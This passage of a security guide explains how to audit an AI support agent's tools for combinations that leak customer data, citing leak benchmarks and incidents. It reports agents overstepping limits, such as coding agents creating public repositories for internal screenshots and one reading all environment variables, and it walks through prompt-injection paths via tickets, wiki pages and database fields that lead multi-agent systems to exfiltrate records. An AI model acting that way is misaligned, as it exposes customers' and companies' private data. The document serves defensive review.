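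This answers the objection, but it makes B harder to judge. The shop might build an agent that reads courier websites and posts delivery news on the public status channel. Because the agent has no access to customer data, a reviewer would probably give it only A and C and approve it. An attacker who controlled one of the pages could make the agent announce that the shop had gone bankrupt. To catch this with Meta's rule, the reviewer has to count the status channel as a sensitive system, and may not think to do so because the channel is public.

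The ten-tool support agent breaks both rules. It needs A to read what customers write and B to look up their orders, so under Meta's rule the shop has to control C, for example by having staff approve every message, invitation and web request. To find ways a hijacked agent could steal data, the shop should keep Willison's narrower outbound condition, because C also covers tools that can change a record but can't show it to anyone outside. It will need Meta's wider condition to find what else a hijacked agent could damage.

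## Leaks that need no attacker

Suppose the shop builds a second, smaller agent that emails its suppliers every night. The agent reads the orders table, identifies fast-selling products and asks each supplier for more. It reads no tickets, emails or web pages, and customers can't type free text into any field it sees, so outsiders have no way to give it instructions. It therefore passes the three-condition rule. Under Meta's Rule of Two it has only B and C, a permitted pair. It could still paste a whole query result into an email and send a phone-case supplier the name and address of everyone who bought a case.

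The agent has a read-send pair, meaning one private-data source and one outbound channel available to the same agent. A pair like this can leak data without an attacker for three reasons:

- The task demands the transfer. A manager tells the agent to send a courier the full customer list, and the agent does so.
- The agent includes more than the task needs. The double-charge post only had to announce the refunds, but the agent added 38 names and email addresses.
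- The user means harm. An employee who is about to leave asks the agent to email the customer list to a private address.

Clearer instructions might have kept the names out of the status post, but they won't help when a manager orders the transfer, because the agent can't complete that task without including the data.

### How MCPHunt separates orders from carelessness

*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents copy secrets during ordinary work. Nobody planted instructions or tampered with a tool. The researchers put fake credentials, in the same formats as real API keys and passwords, in the files, database tables and web pages that the agents would read. They then used a simple text match to detect when an agent had copied one of these values into something it wrote to another server, tool or location.

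The agents had eight MCP servers, which gave them files, a code repository, a knowledge graph, a database, web requests, a clock, shell commands and a browser. Of the 147 tasks, 135 were grouped into nine families by where the data started and where it could end up. The other 12 were controls that required no sensitive data. Five models worked through the tasks with several sets of planted values, for 723 runs per model and 3,615 in all.

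Before running anything, the researchers marked the tasks that an agent couldn't complete without copying a secret. "Export everything to data_export.json" is one of these, because an agent that removed the keys would be disobeying. A request for a database health report isn't, since the report can describe the data without quoting it. Two people outside the team later labelled all 147 tasks and agreed with each other on 138.

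Some cases are debatable. In one task, the user asked the agent to update a database to match a team directory, a web page that listed people's API keys. GPT-5.4 copied two keys into the database's key column. The benchmark counts this as needless, though a reasonable colleague might have done the same. Li and colleagues counted copying as needless whenever the task didn't clearly call for it, so they describe their rate of needless copying as an upper bound.

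### How often the agents copied secrets

These figures come from the 387 runs per model in which the workspace held the main sets of fake credentials:

| Model | Copied a secret, all runs | Copied when the task didn't demand it | Copied when the task demanded it | Produced a useful result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.2% | 11.5% | 71.4% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 13.5% | 81.0% | 78.8% |
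| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 36.4% | 27.1% | 100.0% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.8% | 36.5% | 84.1% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.2% | 41.3% | 88.9% | 92.2% |

MiniMax-M2.7 produced the most useful results but also copied the most secrets, so a company that chooses a model by how well it completes tasks could choose the one that leaks the most. All five models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which may leak less.

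The kind of task predicted needless copying better than the choice of model did. GPT-5.4's overall rates ran from 0% to 74.4% across the nine families, with 39 runs in each:

| Where the data went | All runs | Task demanded the copy | Task didn't demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page to local file, database or knowledge graph | 74.4% | 83.3% of 18 | 66.7% of 21 |
| Through several systems in a row | 46.2% | 100% of 15 | 12.5% of 24 |
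| File to file | 30.8% | 57.1% of 21 | 0% of 18 |
| Database to file or knowledge graph | 28.2% | 100% of 6 | 15.2% of 33 |
| Configuration file to script | 20.5% | No such tasks | 20.5% of 39 |
| Code history to file | 15.4% | 100% of 3 | 8.3% of 36 |
| File or database to shell command | 12.8% | No such tasks | 12.8% of 39 |
| File to document | 2.6% | No such tasks | 2.6% of 39 |
| Secrets met by chance during other work | 0% | No such tasks | 0% of 39 |

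The database row is the closest to the shop's problem. Its 28.2% represents 11 runs, but in six of them the user had told the agent to export everything. The agent copied secrets needlessly in the other five, out of 33 runs where it had a choice. With so few runs, the true rate of needless copying could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 31%.

Li and colleagues suggest that agents do worst with web pages partly because they receive the whole page. An agent querying a database can select names and roles and leave out the column of keys, but an agent reading a web page has to spot the secrets in the text and leave them out itself. When the user asked for a status report on a project dashboard, GPT-5.4 included the administrator's email address in all three runs. The shop's agent also receives tickets, emails and wiki pages whole, so it may well be less careful with them than with order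 records.

The wording of a request also matters. GPT-5.4 copied nothing in 81 runs of tasks that the researchers had worded to avoid steering it towards sensitive files. Support staff can't be expected to word every request that carefully.

### Written instructions and a run-time guard

The researchers then tried adding privacy instructions at three levels of detail. This comparison uses one set of planted values, and its rates include copying that the task demanded:

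| Instructions | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 47.2% | 50.9% |
| A general privacy reminder | 19.6% | 47.2% | 48.1% |
| Specific rules on what to redact | 4.7% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Detailed rules with examples of safe output | 1.9% | 12.0% | 26.9% |

A general reminder had almost no effect on two of the models. Detailed rules cut GPT-5.4's needless copying from 13.9% to 0.3% across all the planted values, and the model produced useful results about as often as before.

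Instructions like these are a weak defence against attackers but more useful against accidents, because nobody is searching for a way around them and halving the failure rate should roughly halve the number of leaks. Even so, if the shop's agent did 200 such tasks a week and 0.3% of them went wrong, it would leak about once every twelve days. The shop would also have to retest the instructions after changing models, since MiniMax-M2.7 still copied secrets in more than a quarter of its runs when given the same text.

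A run-time guard is ordinary software that records which secret values the agent has read and checks each write call for them, so it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Li and colleagues tested one on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using only the web-page family. In 39 matched pairs of runs, a secret reached its destination in 79.5% of runs without the guard and 51.3% of runs with it. The agent finished its tasks about as often either way. The trial was small, and the 95% interval for the reduction in leaks runs from about 11 to 49 percentage points. The guarded and unguarded runs also used different versions of the test software.

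An older comparison on the same model shows a larger drop in leaks, from 40.1% to 4.7% over 387 pairs, but it is less reliable because the runs took place three months apart and 345 of the pairs had differently worded tasks. In the runs that still leaked with the guard on, secrets had also come in through the web-fetching tool, which the guard didn't treat as a source of secrets. This kind of guard depends on a complete list of private-data sources, which the shop needs for its threat model anyway.

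Li and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that the guard cut unsafe writes to zero for four of the five models with no loss of usefulness. They have withdrawn this claim because they found nothing in their data or code that reproduces it.

### From planted keys to customer emails

MCPHunt doesn't measure the shop's case directly, because none of its eight servers could send email. Most of the copied secrets ended up in local files, databases and scripts. A password in the wrong folder is a hazard, but it leaks to outsiders only if one of them can read the folder. An agent might be more careful when writing to a customer than when saving a file, but it might also be less careful with names and addresses than with an obvious password. So the shop can't use 15.2%, or any other figure in the benchmark, as its own leak rate.

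The researchers also wrote all the tasks themselves. Exact matching misses secrets that an agent has reworded, summarised or encoded. To see how much it missed, they had another model read 150 runs in which the agent had seen sensitive data but the software had found no leak. The model flagged 12 runs. Four contained fragments of a secret, and eight only mentioned the kind of secret or where it was kept.

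Another measurement of workplace agents suggests the problem goes beyond planted keys. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 51% and attributes them to models failing to separate useful information from information that doesn't belong in the context. It also reports that more capable models leaked more.

### Screenshots in public repositories

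The 13,000 leaked screenshots that Corvin reported in September 2026 are better evidence that such accidents happen at real companies. The security company Glow found the leak, and its *PixelLeak* traces the images to developers at over 300 organisations and to more than 900 code repositories.

Each case that Glow investigated began when a developer asked a coding agent to show that a visual change worked. The natural place for the screenshots was the pull request, where colleagues review the change, but GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach images to a pull request until 1 September, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026). Images stored in the private repository showed up broken for reviewers, so some agents put them in a public repository.

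Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Opus 5. Its researchers asked the agent to change a header's colour in a Minesweeper game and show the result. The agent created a new public repository for two screenshots, and its recorded reasoning concerned how to make the images display for reviewers.

In these cases the agent shared the content the developer had asked for, but with far too large an audience. A reviewer who looks only for extra data in messages would miss this. The agent also made its own outbound channel, because the developer's GitHub login allowed it to create public repositories. In 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's username, outside the company's GitHub organisation, where its security team was unlikely to look.

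One agent published a utility company's billing records while checking a fix to a manufacturer's billing screen. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) mentions a financial firm whose withdrawal screen for a named client became public. At about a third of the organisations, some developers used gitshot, a free program that puts review screenshots online. In several large companies, the agent had found gitshot by itself.

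The habit could also spread. Within a week, more than a dozen agents at one software vendor had saved the method as a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads and follows, although nobody had decided to make the workaround standard practice. The agents then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

The totals are harder to interpret. The Hacker News points out that Glow hasn't published how it found or counted the images, and that it sells software meant to stop agents from doing this. Outsiders can't check how Glow decided that an agent, and not a developer, had uploaded a given image. Nobody can calculate a leak rate from the count of 13,000 images, because it doesn't show how many separate mistakes there were, how many of the images held customer data, or how many agents did the same work without leaking anything. Glow also hasn't said whether any other outsider downloaded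 the images. The workaround itself is well supported, since GitHub's limitation was real and Glow could reproduce the result.

Agents can also read more than they need. In *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, Udinmwen (2026) reports on a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file, read all the variables on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords.

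### Facts that no single tool returns

In all these cases, a tool returned the private data directly, but an agent can also infer a sensitive fact from several harmless ones. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant preparing a weekly expense report. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. The assistant concludes that the user may be looking for a new job and includes this in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

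Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, has 1,000 invented cases of this kind. In each one there is a task *I*, a set of tool results *o*₁, *o*₂, … and a sensitive conclusion *S* that the task doesn't require. With ⊢ meaning "supports with high confidence", a case must satisfy two conditions:

- No single result is enough: (*I*, {*oᵢ*}) ⊬ *S* for every *i*.
- Some set *M* of two or more results is enough: (*I*, *M*) ⊢ *S*.

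Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed a sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. The leak rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tool results to 93.4% when it depended on five. One task was to check whether two records in a background review matched. GPT-5.4 confirmed that they did, while Qwen3-32B added that the marker they shared referred to custody and a court outcome.

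These rates are high partly because the researchers built each case by splitting a sensitive conclusion into fragments and putting each fragment in a result that the agent needed for its task. An agent that picked the intended tools therefore saw every fragment, and the models picked exactly those tools in about 88% to 97% of cases, depending on how many the task needed. Qiao and colleagues say that the results don't estimate how often this happens in real use. They also looked for the conclusion in the agent's final answer, which may go only to the user, and didn't test messages to outsiders.

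Instructions helped less than they had in MCPHunt. Letting four of the models reason before answering lowered their average from 89.4% to 81.4%, and the best privacy instruction brought it down to 69.8%. Extra training of one model reduced its rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of cases. A guard that looks for known secret values would have nothing to match, because the sensitive sentence doesn't appear in any tool's output.

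The shop should therefore extend its rule for the database tool to every other tool, and label a tool P if its output would be sensitive when combined with anything else the agent can read. For example, a wiki page might list the contents of each parcel by parcel number, and a courier's website might show the recipient's name for each number. A reviewer could easily leave the P label off the tools that read these two sources, although together their outputs reveal what each customer bought.

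### When the user means harm

Neither benchmark covers dishonest users, but MCPHunt hints at how models might respond to them. When the task required the agent to copy a secret, the models did so in 71% to 100% of runs. An employee who wants to steal the customer list can word the request as an ordinary export, and the model has little information to distinguish it from an honest one.

If the employee can already read the whole customers table and send email, the agent adds speed but no new access. The risk is greater when the agent has wider access than the person using it. A temporary worker who can open only the tickets assigned to them could get every customer's address by asking the shop's agent, because its database role can read all the addresses. The shop should therefore compare, for each read-send pair, what the agent can read and send with what its least trusted user can read and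 send.

### What this does to the three-condition rule

Willison's lethal trifecta remains a good test for the risk of data theft by outsiders, but removing an agent's exposure to untrusted content does not prevent leaks caused by a careless attachment or a dishonest employee.

The shop therefore has to list its read-send pairs separately, whether or not the agent reads anything an outsider wrote. This list will be longer than the list of tool sets that meet the three conditions, because every such set contains a read-send pair, and many other pairs involve no untrusted content. For each pair, the reviewer should note whether any legitimate task needs private data to pass between the two tools. Ticket replies need it, since customers ask about their own orders. The status channel never needs a customer's name, so any name that appears there is a mistake.

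## Listing the combinations step by step

The shop has two things to look for: sets of tools that would let an attacker steal data, and read-send pairs that could leak it by accident. A reviewer can list both with a spreadsheet, in six steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call and the credential it uses.
2. Label each tool P, U, O, any mixture of these, or nothing.
3. List the read-send pairs.
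4. List the minimal dangerous sets. Such a set carries P, U and O between its tools, and loses at least one label if the reviewer takes any tool away.
5. List the flows. A flow assigns a tool to each of three roles: where the instruction enters, where the agent reads the data, and where the data leaves.
6. Add the paths that run through stored data, memory and other agents.

### Tools and credentials

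The best starting point is the tool list that the application sends to the model, because a design document may be out of date. The reviewer then adds anything the agent can do without a listed tool, such as showing an image in a reply. *AgentFlow* (2026) presents software that builds a similar inventory from an agent's code and also lists prompts, models, memory and any other agents the agent can reach. The shop should record memory and other agents now, because it will need them in step 6.

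Credentials belong on the list because they often allow more than the tools do. The shop's inbox and email tools probably share one mail account. As long as the agent can use that account only through those two tools, it can do only what they allow. If the shop later adds a tool that runs arbitrary commands, the agent may be able to do anything its logins permit, and the reviewer has to label the new tool accordingly.

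### The labelled table

These are the labels for the shop's ten tools:

| Tool | Labels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | P, U | It returns customers' orders and addresses, along with text that customers typed. |
| Inbox reading | P, U | Customers' messages are private, and anyone can write to the mailbox. |
| Wiki search | P | The pages are internal, and only employees write them. |
| Web fetch | U, O | Strangers write the pages, and site owners can read the requested addresses. |
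| Status post | O | Anyone can read the channel. |
| Email | O | The agent can write to any address. |
| Ticket reply | O | The customer receives it. |
| Calendar invitation | O | Every guest receives the description. |
| Clock | None | It runs on the shop's own server. |
| Calculator | None | It runs on the shop's own server. |

The wiki has no U because this example assumes that employees never paste customers' emails into it. The example also assumes that a developer has tested the window where staff read replies and found that it doesn't load outside images.

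Three of the tools have two labels. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead sorts tools into trusted retrieval, untrusted retrieval and action, which is simpler but would force the shop to choose one category for web fetch. It also leaves out privacy, since "trusted" retrieval means the company controls the source, whether or not the contents are secret. If the shop allowed one label per tool and chose P for the database and U for the inbox and web fetch, it would find 16 dangerous sets of three tools and conclude that the database and email tools are safe together.

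MCP servers can supply some information about their tools, but not enough to label them. In a March post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four optional hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open world of outside entities. None indicates whether the tool's output is private. The open-world hint could apply to both fetching a web page and sending an email, although only the fetch brings in untrusted text. Many servers provide no hints, and a malicious server can provide false ones. The post lists five proposals for new annotations, including one on trust and sensitivity from GitHub and OpenAI.

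Labelling by hand gets tedious when an agent has many tools. Willison (2025) quotes Tim Kellogg, who put about 200 tools in a spreadsheet and had a language model label them while he focused on writing precise criteria. Kellogg used red for tools that expose the agent to untrusted instructions and blue for actions an attacker should never be able to trigger. The approach should also work with P, U and O. Someone still has to check the labels, because a missing one removes every combination that depends on it, and the spreadsheet won't show that anything is missing.

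### Fifteen read-send pairs

Three tools have a P and five have an O. No tool has both, so there are 3 × 5 = 15 read-send pairs. The table shows whether the support agent's normal work requires private data to pass between the tools in each pair:

| Data from | Web fetch | Status post | Email | Ticket reply | Calendar invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Yes, a tracking number | No | Yes, order details | Yes, order details | Yes, the customer's address |
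| Inbox | Yes, a tracking number | No | Yes, a reply to the sender | Yes, details the customer sent | Yes, the sender's address |
| Wiki | No | No | No | No | No |

Any of the 15 combinations could leak data without an attacker. In seven of them, the agent never has a legitimate reason to send private data, so any it sends is the result of a mistake or theft. The other eight are harder to police because the shop has to distinguish a customer's own order from somebody else's.

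The "No" in the wiki row depends on the shop publishing its refund policy elsewhere. If the agent has to quote the policy from the wiki, the shop should mark the policy pages as public and keep the "No" for the rest.

### Eleven minimal dangerous sets

The database tool has labels P and U, so pairing it with any of the five outbound tools completes the three labels and gives five dangerous sets. The inbox gives five more in the same way. Wiki search has only P, but web fetch has both U and O, so those two tools make the eleventh set.

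All eleven minimal sets contain two tools. In a minimal set of three, each tool would have to supply a label that the other two lack. On this list, wiki search is the only tool that supplies P without U, and web fetch is the only one that could then supply U without P. Those two are already dangerous together, so a set that added a third tool would not be minimal.

The shop can use the minimal sets to decide which tools to grant. When a team asks for a new agent, the reviewer checks whether its tools include any of the eleven sets. If they don't, the agent lacks at least one of the three conditions for theft by an outsider. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible subsets of the ten tools, counting the empty one, 808 contain at least one of the eleven sets. The largest subsets that contain none of them have seven tools. One of these consists of wiki search, the clock, the calculator and every outbound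 tool except web fetch. An agent with these tools could still leak wiki pages by accident, because it has four read-send pairs.

### Forty-five flows

To count flows, the reviewer multiplies the number of tools that can play each role. Untrusted instructions can enter through three tools, three can read private data, and five can send it out, which makes 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 flows. One tool can play two roles, as these examples show:

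| Instruction enters through | Agent reads data with | Data leaves through |
|---|---|---|
| Database query (a customer's ticket) | Database query | Ticket reply |
| Web fetch | Wiki search | Web fetch |
| Database query (a customer's ticket) | Wiki search | Email |

The last example shows why the shop needs a list of flows as well as a list of sets. Wiki search and email are not a dangerous set, because neither brings in untrusted text. But if the agent also has the database tool, an attacker can plant instructions in a ticket to search the wiki and email out the results. The three tools together are dangerous but not a minimal set, because the database and email tools are already dangerous without the wiki.

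A team that wrote blocking rules only for the eleven minimal sets would therefore leave the wiki exposed. Twelve of the 45 flows send wiki data out through a status post, an email, a ticket reply or a calendar invitation, and none of these four pairings with the wiki is a minimal set. The minimal sets are the right guide for deciding which tools to withhold. Once the shop has decided to grant the tools, it needs the list of flows to decide which transfers to block.

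A flow records what fills each role but does not fully specify the order. The agent may already have a customer's address in its context when it opens the web page that contains the attacker's instruction. This reverses the first two steps of the exploit path that *Agents Rule of Two* describes, which runs from untrusted input to private data to outside action. A rule that blocks an email only when the agent read private data after the untrusted page would miss this attack.

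### Why sets of up to three tools are enough

Invariant Labs (2025) introduced toxic flow analysis and argued that securing an agent means considering every possible combination of its tools. Fifty tools have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion, too many for a reviewer or an ordinary computer to check one by one. But the danger depends only on the labels, so a much smaller search covers all the combinations.

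Let *L*(*T*) be the labels carried by at least one tool in a set *T*. The set is dangerous when *L*(*T*) contains P, U and O. The proof has three steps:

1. Adding a tool never removes a label. If every tool in *S* is also in *T*, then *L*(*S*) ⊆ *L*(*T*). A set that contains a dangerous set is therefore dangerous too.
2. From any dangerous set, choose one tool that carries P, one that carries U and one that carries O. Some of these may be the same tool, so the choice contains at most three tools, and they are dangerous by themselves.
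3. If the original set is minimal, it can't contain anything else, because the reviewer could take the extra tool away and still have all three labels. Every minimal dangerous set therefore has at most three tools.

For *n* tools, the number of sets to check is at most

*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6.

Ten tools give 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 sets of one, two or three tools, and fifty give 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,875. A short script can check all the sets in either case almost instantly, starting with single tools, then pairs, then triples, and skipping any set that contains a dangerous one it has already found. With Kellogg's two colours, the same proof gives a limit of two tools per set.

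*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a more general result. In Spera's model too, every part of a safe set is safe, and a finite list of minimal unsafe sets separates the safe sets from the unsafe ones. Combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one, as with the wiki and web fetch tools. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation isn't new and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. Here, the model is mainly useful for tools whose labels depend on one another.

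### What the shortcut assumes

The counts depend on correct labels. If the shop's calculator turned out to run on an outside company's server, it would get an O, and the lists would grow to 18 read-send pairs, 13 minimal sets and 54 flows. The shortcut would find all of them, but only after someone corrected the label.

The proof also assumes that all the tools share one context. If software outside the model clears the context before certain calls, some of the listed flows can't happen, and the shop only does some unnecessary work. It is worse if data or instructions persist from one session to the next, because they create paths that are missing from the list.

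Lastly, no tool's label may depend on which other tools the agent has. In the earlier parcel example, two tools revealed a named person's purchases only when used together. If a reviewer gave neither tool a P, those two plus one tool labelled only U and one labelled only O would form a minimal dangerous set of four, which a search limited to three tools would miss.

The simplest fix is to give both tools a P, as the shop's labelling rule already requires. This restores the three-tool limit but also raises false alarms about agents that have only one of the two. Spera's method is more precise. The reviewer writes a rule that the two tools together produce P, and software applies every rule whose conditions are all present. It repeats this until nothing new appears, then checks the labels. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of ordinary tool use included a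 step that needed several capabilities at once. Those runs did not involve leaks, but they suggest that such dependencies are common enough to look for.

### When the wiki picks up customers' text

Now suppose the shop sets up another agent that copies the notes customers leave on their orders into the wiki every night, so that staff can search them. The support agent keeps the same ten tools and permissions. But its wiki search can now return text that a stranger wrote, so the wiki's labels change from P to P and U.

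| List | Before the copying | After the copying |
|---|---|---|
| Read-send pairs | 15 | 15 |
| Minimal dangerous sets | 11 | 15 |
| Flows | 45 | 60 |

The four new sets combine the wiki with the status post, email, ticket reply and calendar invitation tools. All 15 new flows start with an instruction in the wiki. An agent with only wiki search and email would have passed the three-condition test the day before but now fails it. Nobody changed that agent, so a review triggered by changes to its tools would have missed the problem.

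To find paths like this, the reviewer can draw a graph. Every table, wiki, memory store and agent is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that text can pass in that direction. The labels then spread along the arrows:

1. Label each store P or U, or both, according to what people and outside systems put into it.
2. Give each agent the P and U labels of everything it reads, and an O if it has an outbound channel.
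3. Give each store the P and U labels of every agent that writes to it, and treat messages between agents in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no label changes.

The procedure always finishes, because it only adds labels and each node can gain at most two. The third label, O, doesn't spread, because the ability to send stays with the agent that has it. Stolen data could leave through any agent that ends up with all three labels, and the reviewer can follow the arrows backwards to see where the instruction and the data came from.

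This is deliberately cautious. It assumes that everything an agent writes carries the labels of everything the agent has read, even if it writes only a number. When ordinary code produces the number, the reviewer can leave the arrow out.

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) uses a more selective search to find leaks between agent skills that each look clean. The search starts from outputs marked private and follows the data from skill to skill. It treats a branch as safe and stops there if the data passes through sanitisation or explicit authorisation. This reduces false alarms, provided that sanitisation really removes the private data. If the data reaches an unauthorised network send, the search reports a possible violation. It also records where the data came from, so a reviewer can see the whole path.

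### Memory across sessions

An agent's memory also belongs in the graph as a node, because it can carry private data from one session to another. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on the first day. On the fourth day, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and uses it. If the agent sent that report to a supplier, the read and the send would happen in sessions three days apart, and neither session's log would show both. The paper's software saves the labels along with the memory and restores them in the later session.

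Saved notes can also carry an attacker's instructions into a later session, and *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) proposes a defence for agents that read email. The defence permanently labels each memory entry when the agent writes it. A session that reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted entry becomes tainted and stays tainted until it ends, and software outside the model blocks its outbound calls. The paper argues that no series of emails can complete the theft under these rules. The guarantee covers only tools marked as outbound, so it relies on correct O labels.

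### Two safe agents and one dangerous path

Suppose the shop adds two agents. A case agent reads the database and the inbox, then writes summaries of difficult cases in the wiki. A briefing agent reads the wiki and emails a weekly digest to an outside call centre.

Different people review the two agents, and both agents pass the three-condition test. The case agent has P and U but no O, because only employees can read the wiki. The briefing agent has P and O but, according to the wiki's original label, no U.

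An attacker can still steal data by sending one email to the support mailbox. The case agent reads the planted instructions, looks up other customers' records and puts them in a wiki page, along with further instructions. The briefing agent reads the page and emails the records out. When the reviewer spreads the labels through the graph, P and U pass from the case agent to the wiki and then to the briefing agent, which ends up with all three labels.

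*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) explains why checking each agent separately can't solve this. The case agent saves a summary in the same way whether or not another agent will later email it. A check limited to the case agent's actions can't tell the two situations apart, so it will either allow the theft or block harmless work. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes attaching the labels to the file. When another agent reads the file and tries to send something, software blocks the call unless an authorized person has removed the private data or cleared it for release.

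*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model for failures of civilian control, examines a package of four permissions. No single permission allows a violation, but two of the six pairs do, and so does every group of three. In each dangerous pair, the two permissions are approved separately by different offices. In the paper's model, several agents together can do nothing that one agent with all their permissions couldn't do. The extra risk comes from approving the agents one at a time.

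Spera gives a quick test for this, in which the reviewer pools all the agents' tools and checks whether the pool contains a minimal dangerous set. The test can raise false alarms, because two agents that share no files, memory or messages can't combine their abilities. The shop could therefore start with the pooled test and draw the graph only for groups that fail it.

The graph also needs arrows for messages between agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out that memory and these messages both hold sensitive data and give it a path to move. When the other agent belongs to a different organisation, the message also crosses a trust boundary, so the shop should label that channel O.

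### Demonstrations with several agents

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a common arrangement in which a central agent, the orchestrator, delegates work to specialists. One specialist queried an employee database and the other sent emails. The database agent had P and U but couldn't send anything, while the email agent had O but no access to the database.

When an ordinary employee used the system, its access controls kept the database agent from reading the private table or even detecting that it existed. The attacker got around this by planting instructions in a department-name field of the public table and waiting for someone with more privileges to ask a routine question. The database agent then fetched employees' social security numbers and sent the orchestrator a request to email them, which the orchestrator passed to the email agent.

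Four of the five models were vulnerable to at least one attack. When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once every seven to nine queries, and GPT-4.1 about once every 34 to 56. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in this arrangement. All these models are now old, and the best current ones would probably do better.

A test that mixed models is more relevant to labelling. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the specialists, attacks succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model paraphrased the planted instructions, so the text that reached the orchestrator didn't look suspicious. This is a reason to keep the U on summarised text, and it shows that one resistant model doesn't protect the whole group.

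AppOmni, which sells monitoring for agents, found a similar path in Now Assist, a commercial ServiceNow product whose agents handle support tickets and other records. A user with few privileges opened a ticket containing instructions, and an administrator later asked an agent to categorise it. That agent couldn't edit records, so the system found another agent that could. The second agent copied a private ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

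The agent that edits records would have failed the three-condition test by itself, because it can read tickets and write to ones that outsiders see. The categorising agent would have passed, but agents published to the same channel join one team by default and can find each other, which creates an arrow that many administrators don't know about. The agents also ran with the administrator's privileges. ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Its customers can remove the arrow by putting agents in separate teams.

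### What agents pass to each other

The graph assumes that an agent may pass on anything it has read. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how often agents pass on more than they should. Each of their 1,000 scenarios had a collection of private fields, typically 29, of which the task required about three. A scheduling agent might need a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. Five models worked through the scenarios, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker, which produced 4,979 usable paired runs. The table shows how often at least one unneeded field appeared:

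| Where it appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between the agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Splitting the work among agents reduced leaks in the final output, although El Yagoubi and colleagues note that the coordinator's more structured prompts may explain part of the difference. The agents also shared much more data with each other than they needed to. In 41.7% of all runs, private data spread internally but an audit of final outputs alone would have found no leak. Those runs made up about 60% of the runs with a leak anywhere.

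In scenarios without an attacker, messages between agents contained unneeded data in 69.3% of runs, almost the same as the overall figure, so attackers weren't the main cause. The paper reports much lower rates, from 28% to 35%, in a smaller test of four agent frameworks, and attributes the gap to the absence of attacks there. But the 69.3% also came from scenarios without an attacker, so the difference probably comes from the tasks or the test setup.

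A "leak" here means over-sharing, and most of these cases would not be breaches. If the coordinator and the worker belong to the same company and nobody else can read their messages, the data hasn't reached an outsider. Over-sharing still matters to the shop because it gives agents access to private data they don't need, including any agents that can send messages outside the company.

The rates also ranged from 28.1% of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large, and newer models may share less. The study covered only pairs of agents. About 82% of the detections depended on another model's judgement, though an expert who checked a sample of 100 agreed with 94. Even the lowest rate is too high for a reviewer to leave an arrow out of the graph just because an agent has instructions to pass on only what is necessary.

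In a separate set of scenarios without attackers, an output filter cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% but left the leak rate in internal messages at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a prototype that also removed unneeded fields from messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal over-sharing from 31.5% to 2.4%. The agents' task completion rate fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents legitimately needed data that the prototype removed.

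## Finding combinations automatically

A reviewer can label the shop's ten tools by hand in an afternoon. A larger company may have dozens of agents and hundreds of tools, and will want software to help. Software can easily list the combinations once the tools are labelled, but labelling is harder to automate because the software has to work out what each tool can do from its description or code.

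### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs published toxic flow analysis in July 2025, a month after the security company Snyk announced it had acquired Invariant. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps. The software first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, recording how far each tool's content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. It then finds and scores the sequences that would cause a security violation. The software can build the graph using records of agents at work as well as configuration files.

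Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines a data-leak toxic flow as one with an untrusted content tool, a private data tool and a public sink tool. These correspond to U, P and O, and one tool may fill all three roles. A destructive toxic flow needs only untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting files or sending money. This second definition would cover the agent that could delete the shop's archive but couldn't leak it.

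Neither definition covers accidents, so a company that uses this method still has to list its read-send pairs separately.

### What Agent Scan does now

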